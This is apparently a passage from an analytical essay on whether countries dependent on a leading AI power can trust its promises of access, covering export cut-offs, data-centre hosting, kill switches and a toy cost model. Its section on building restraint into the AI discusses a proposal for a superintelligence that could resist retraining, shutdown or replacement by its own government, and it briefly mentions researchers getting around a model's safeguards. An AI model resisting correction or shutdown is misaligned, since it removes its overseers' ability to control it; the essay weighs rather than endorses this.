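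In *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben, 2026), Ikenberry said in February that the order had become more likely to collapse because the administration was deliberately trying to undermine it. A president cannot leave NATO without Congress but can hollow it out alone. Even a successor who wanted to restore the old relationships would meet suspicion, since other governments now know that American voters can reverse course again. Ikenberry proposes that Congress take back some control over tariffs and security policy, to make it harder for a president to undo a predecessor's promises.

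China would have a similar problem if it became the AI leader. Ikenberry admits that turmoil in Washington makes Beijing look steadier, but he doubts that many democracies will follow a state without an independent judiciary. Worried governments would probably cite Hong Kong. In 1984, when China's economy was smaller than Britain's, the two countries agreed that Hong Kong would keep a high degree of autonomy for fifty years after its return in 1997. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the agreement no longer had practical significance. Britain says China broke the agreement with the national security law of 2020, which China denies.

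### Guarantees of access

Marshall Plan aid helped pay for machinery that Europeans kept whatever Washington did next. A follower that loses access to a hosted AI model keeps very little, so it has to rely more on the leader's promise.

Leicht thinks ordinary subscriptions are too weak for this purpose, because AI developers often change their prices and products and customers can rarely enforce the conditions of access. He expects the long-term agreements in his "compute for access" proposal to be more reliable. But the June 2026 directive showed that a government can stop a company from keeping such an agreement, since Anthropic wanted to continue serving its foreign customers and its government forbade it. According to Mayer Brown, the order came as a letter to Anthropic alone, so customers had no proposed rule to comment on. They might not have won compensation either. Under the commercial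 code that nearly every American state applies to sales of goods such as chips, a seller that fails to deliver because it obeyed a government order in good faith has not broken its contract.

An agreement between governments would at least bind the party that can order access cut off. It could require ninety days' notice and continued service for hospitals. But such agreements are also fragile. Leicht names the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States as perhaps the closest thing to what he has in mind, and notes that it has stalled. A supplier could also ration access and blame a shortage of computing power, which a customer would find hard to disprove.

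Written terms still make a breach easier for other followers to see. Leicht expects an outright cut-off to destroy the exporting country's credibility for a long time. The June episode gives this only weak support, because the EU signed the Pax Silica declaration while the cut-off was still in force. But governments may have expected a quick settlement, and a longer cut-off, or one with political demands attached, might have deterred them.

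Davidson's plan, published by Forethought, calls for middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. Equal commercial terms suit AI companies, which gain customers, and buyers can check them fairly easily by comparing prices and model versions. Military access is much harder to secure because governments have reason to keep their best weapons to themselves. Davidson also suggests buying large stakes in AI companies once they go public, in return for guarantees, but a foreign shareholder, like a customer, could not overrule an export order.

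### Chips and models on the follower's soil

Hosting data centres gives a follower leverage over the leader. If the leader broke its promise, the follower could seize them, and the AI companies would lose billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Both sides would then have something to lose from a dispute. Davidson argues that the data centres also strengthen the AI companies in their dealings with Washington.

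A follower's control over the model depends on who runs the data centre. If an American firm operates it and holds the passwords, the firm can shut the model off from abroad, leaving the follower with chips and no model. A follower whose own staff run a copy of the model can keep using it. But verification systems like the one G42 offered Washington could weaken that control. A chip that regularly has to prove where it is could, in principle, be designed to stop working when the leader withdraws its approval.

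Davidson's most drastic suggestion, which he credits to the AI Futures Project, is to give allies kill switches on data centres in the United States. If Washington built superintelligence and then withdrew the allies' access, they could destroy the data centres. He expects this to become possible only late, once governments understand what is at stake. But by then the leader would need its allies less and would have little reason to accept such a threat on its own territory. The threat would also work only if Washington believed the allies would carry out what amounts to an act of war. An accident or a saboteur might also trigger a switch.

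### Informed dependence

Chatham House proposes a more modest approach called "informed dependence", in which a state that aligns with a superpower knows what it is exchanging, watches for changes, and keeps the ability to leave. Chatham House advises the state to use assets such as energy, location and market access to win concessions when it aligns, which is sensible because they are likely to be worth most then. The state should also keep enough technical staff to test foreign AI systems. Without them, it might not notice if its supplier began to provide a weaker version.

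In the two-period example, suppose the government keeps a second supplier at a cost of 1 a year. This lowers the value of joining from 8 to 7 a year while the leader keeps its terms, but raises it from 1 to 4 a year if the leader withdraws them. If the first period lasts two years, the chance that the leader will keep its promise has to be only 0.17 for joining to be worthwhile, down from 0.46.

A second supplier gives a follower an alternative if the leader breaks its promises, but aligning with the leader can cut off that supplier. Chatham House warns that states which align lose access to the rival bloc's technology, markets and partnerships. A supplier from a friendly third country might avoid this problem, but none exists for the most advanced chips.

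### Building restraint into the AI

In case middle powers lose their economic and military weight anyway, Davidson proposes that they demand a safeguard: the United States should build its superintelligence to refuse to help attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The AI would still help Americans become much richer than everyone else. Unlike an ordinary promise, this one would not depend on the leader's future wishes, because the leader would be unable to break it.

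Davidson makes the hopeful argument that the United States would lose little by giving up the option of conquering other countries. Conquest isn't an important American goal, he says, and in return those countries would cooperate economically, leave American data centres alone and not threaten nuclear war.

Davidson also explains why it might fail. To be binding, the restraint would have to survive everything a later American government might try, including retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws, and sending the army to destroy its data centres. The United States would therefore have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently. He expects this to be unpopular and says it might seem "insane" to Americans.

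Verification would be just as hard. Inspectors could perhaps check how developers trained the system, but they would also have to show that no group of people and other AIs could ever overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. The problem starts well before superintelligence. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, and a government that controlled the model itself could do far more.

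Davidson thinks the realistic path is a gradual transfer of control, with no clear moment after which humans could no longer take it back. That means followers would never know when the promise had become safe to rely on, and their leverage would be shrinking all the while, so he wants them to start now with smaller demands. They could ask to see the rules that govern powerful AI systems used by the US government, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

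Even an AI that perfectly respected other countries' sovereignty would address only some of followers' fears. It would refuse to help with an invasion, but it might still let its owner raise prices or cut off access, unless "sovereignty" included a right to buy. Davidson suggests also training superintelligence to guarantee equal access, but this would take away something the leader actually uses, so it would be harder for Davidson to argue that the leader would lose nothing by accepting the restraint.

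### What would make followers leave?

Fiammenghi expects states to desert a leader as soon as they realise it has tricked them. But when Napoleon and Hitler attacked their larger partners, their smaller partners mostly stayed until the leader was losing. In the two-period example, a government that has lost its good terms and has no other supplier gets 1 a year. Even if it is angry, it will stay if leaving would bring it less than that.

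Walt expects dependent states to put up with pressure if they need the leader's market or fear another country more. But he thinks a predatory leader will eventually fail, because a world with several great powers gives its followers ways to reduce their dependence. This prediction fits trade better than advanced chips. Followers would have more reason to leave if China's chip production caught up, or if the threat that made them seek Washington's protection receded. Ikenberry thinks many democracies would rather cooperate with one another than move to Beijing, but they would need their own suppliers to do so.

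A fallback also affects how the leader treats followers that stay. If a government could get 4 a year elsewhere, a leader that wanted to keep it as a follower would have to offer at least 4. Under a rule like the one in the draft Pax Silica letter, followers might have to give up their alternatives before they knew how the leader would treat them.
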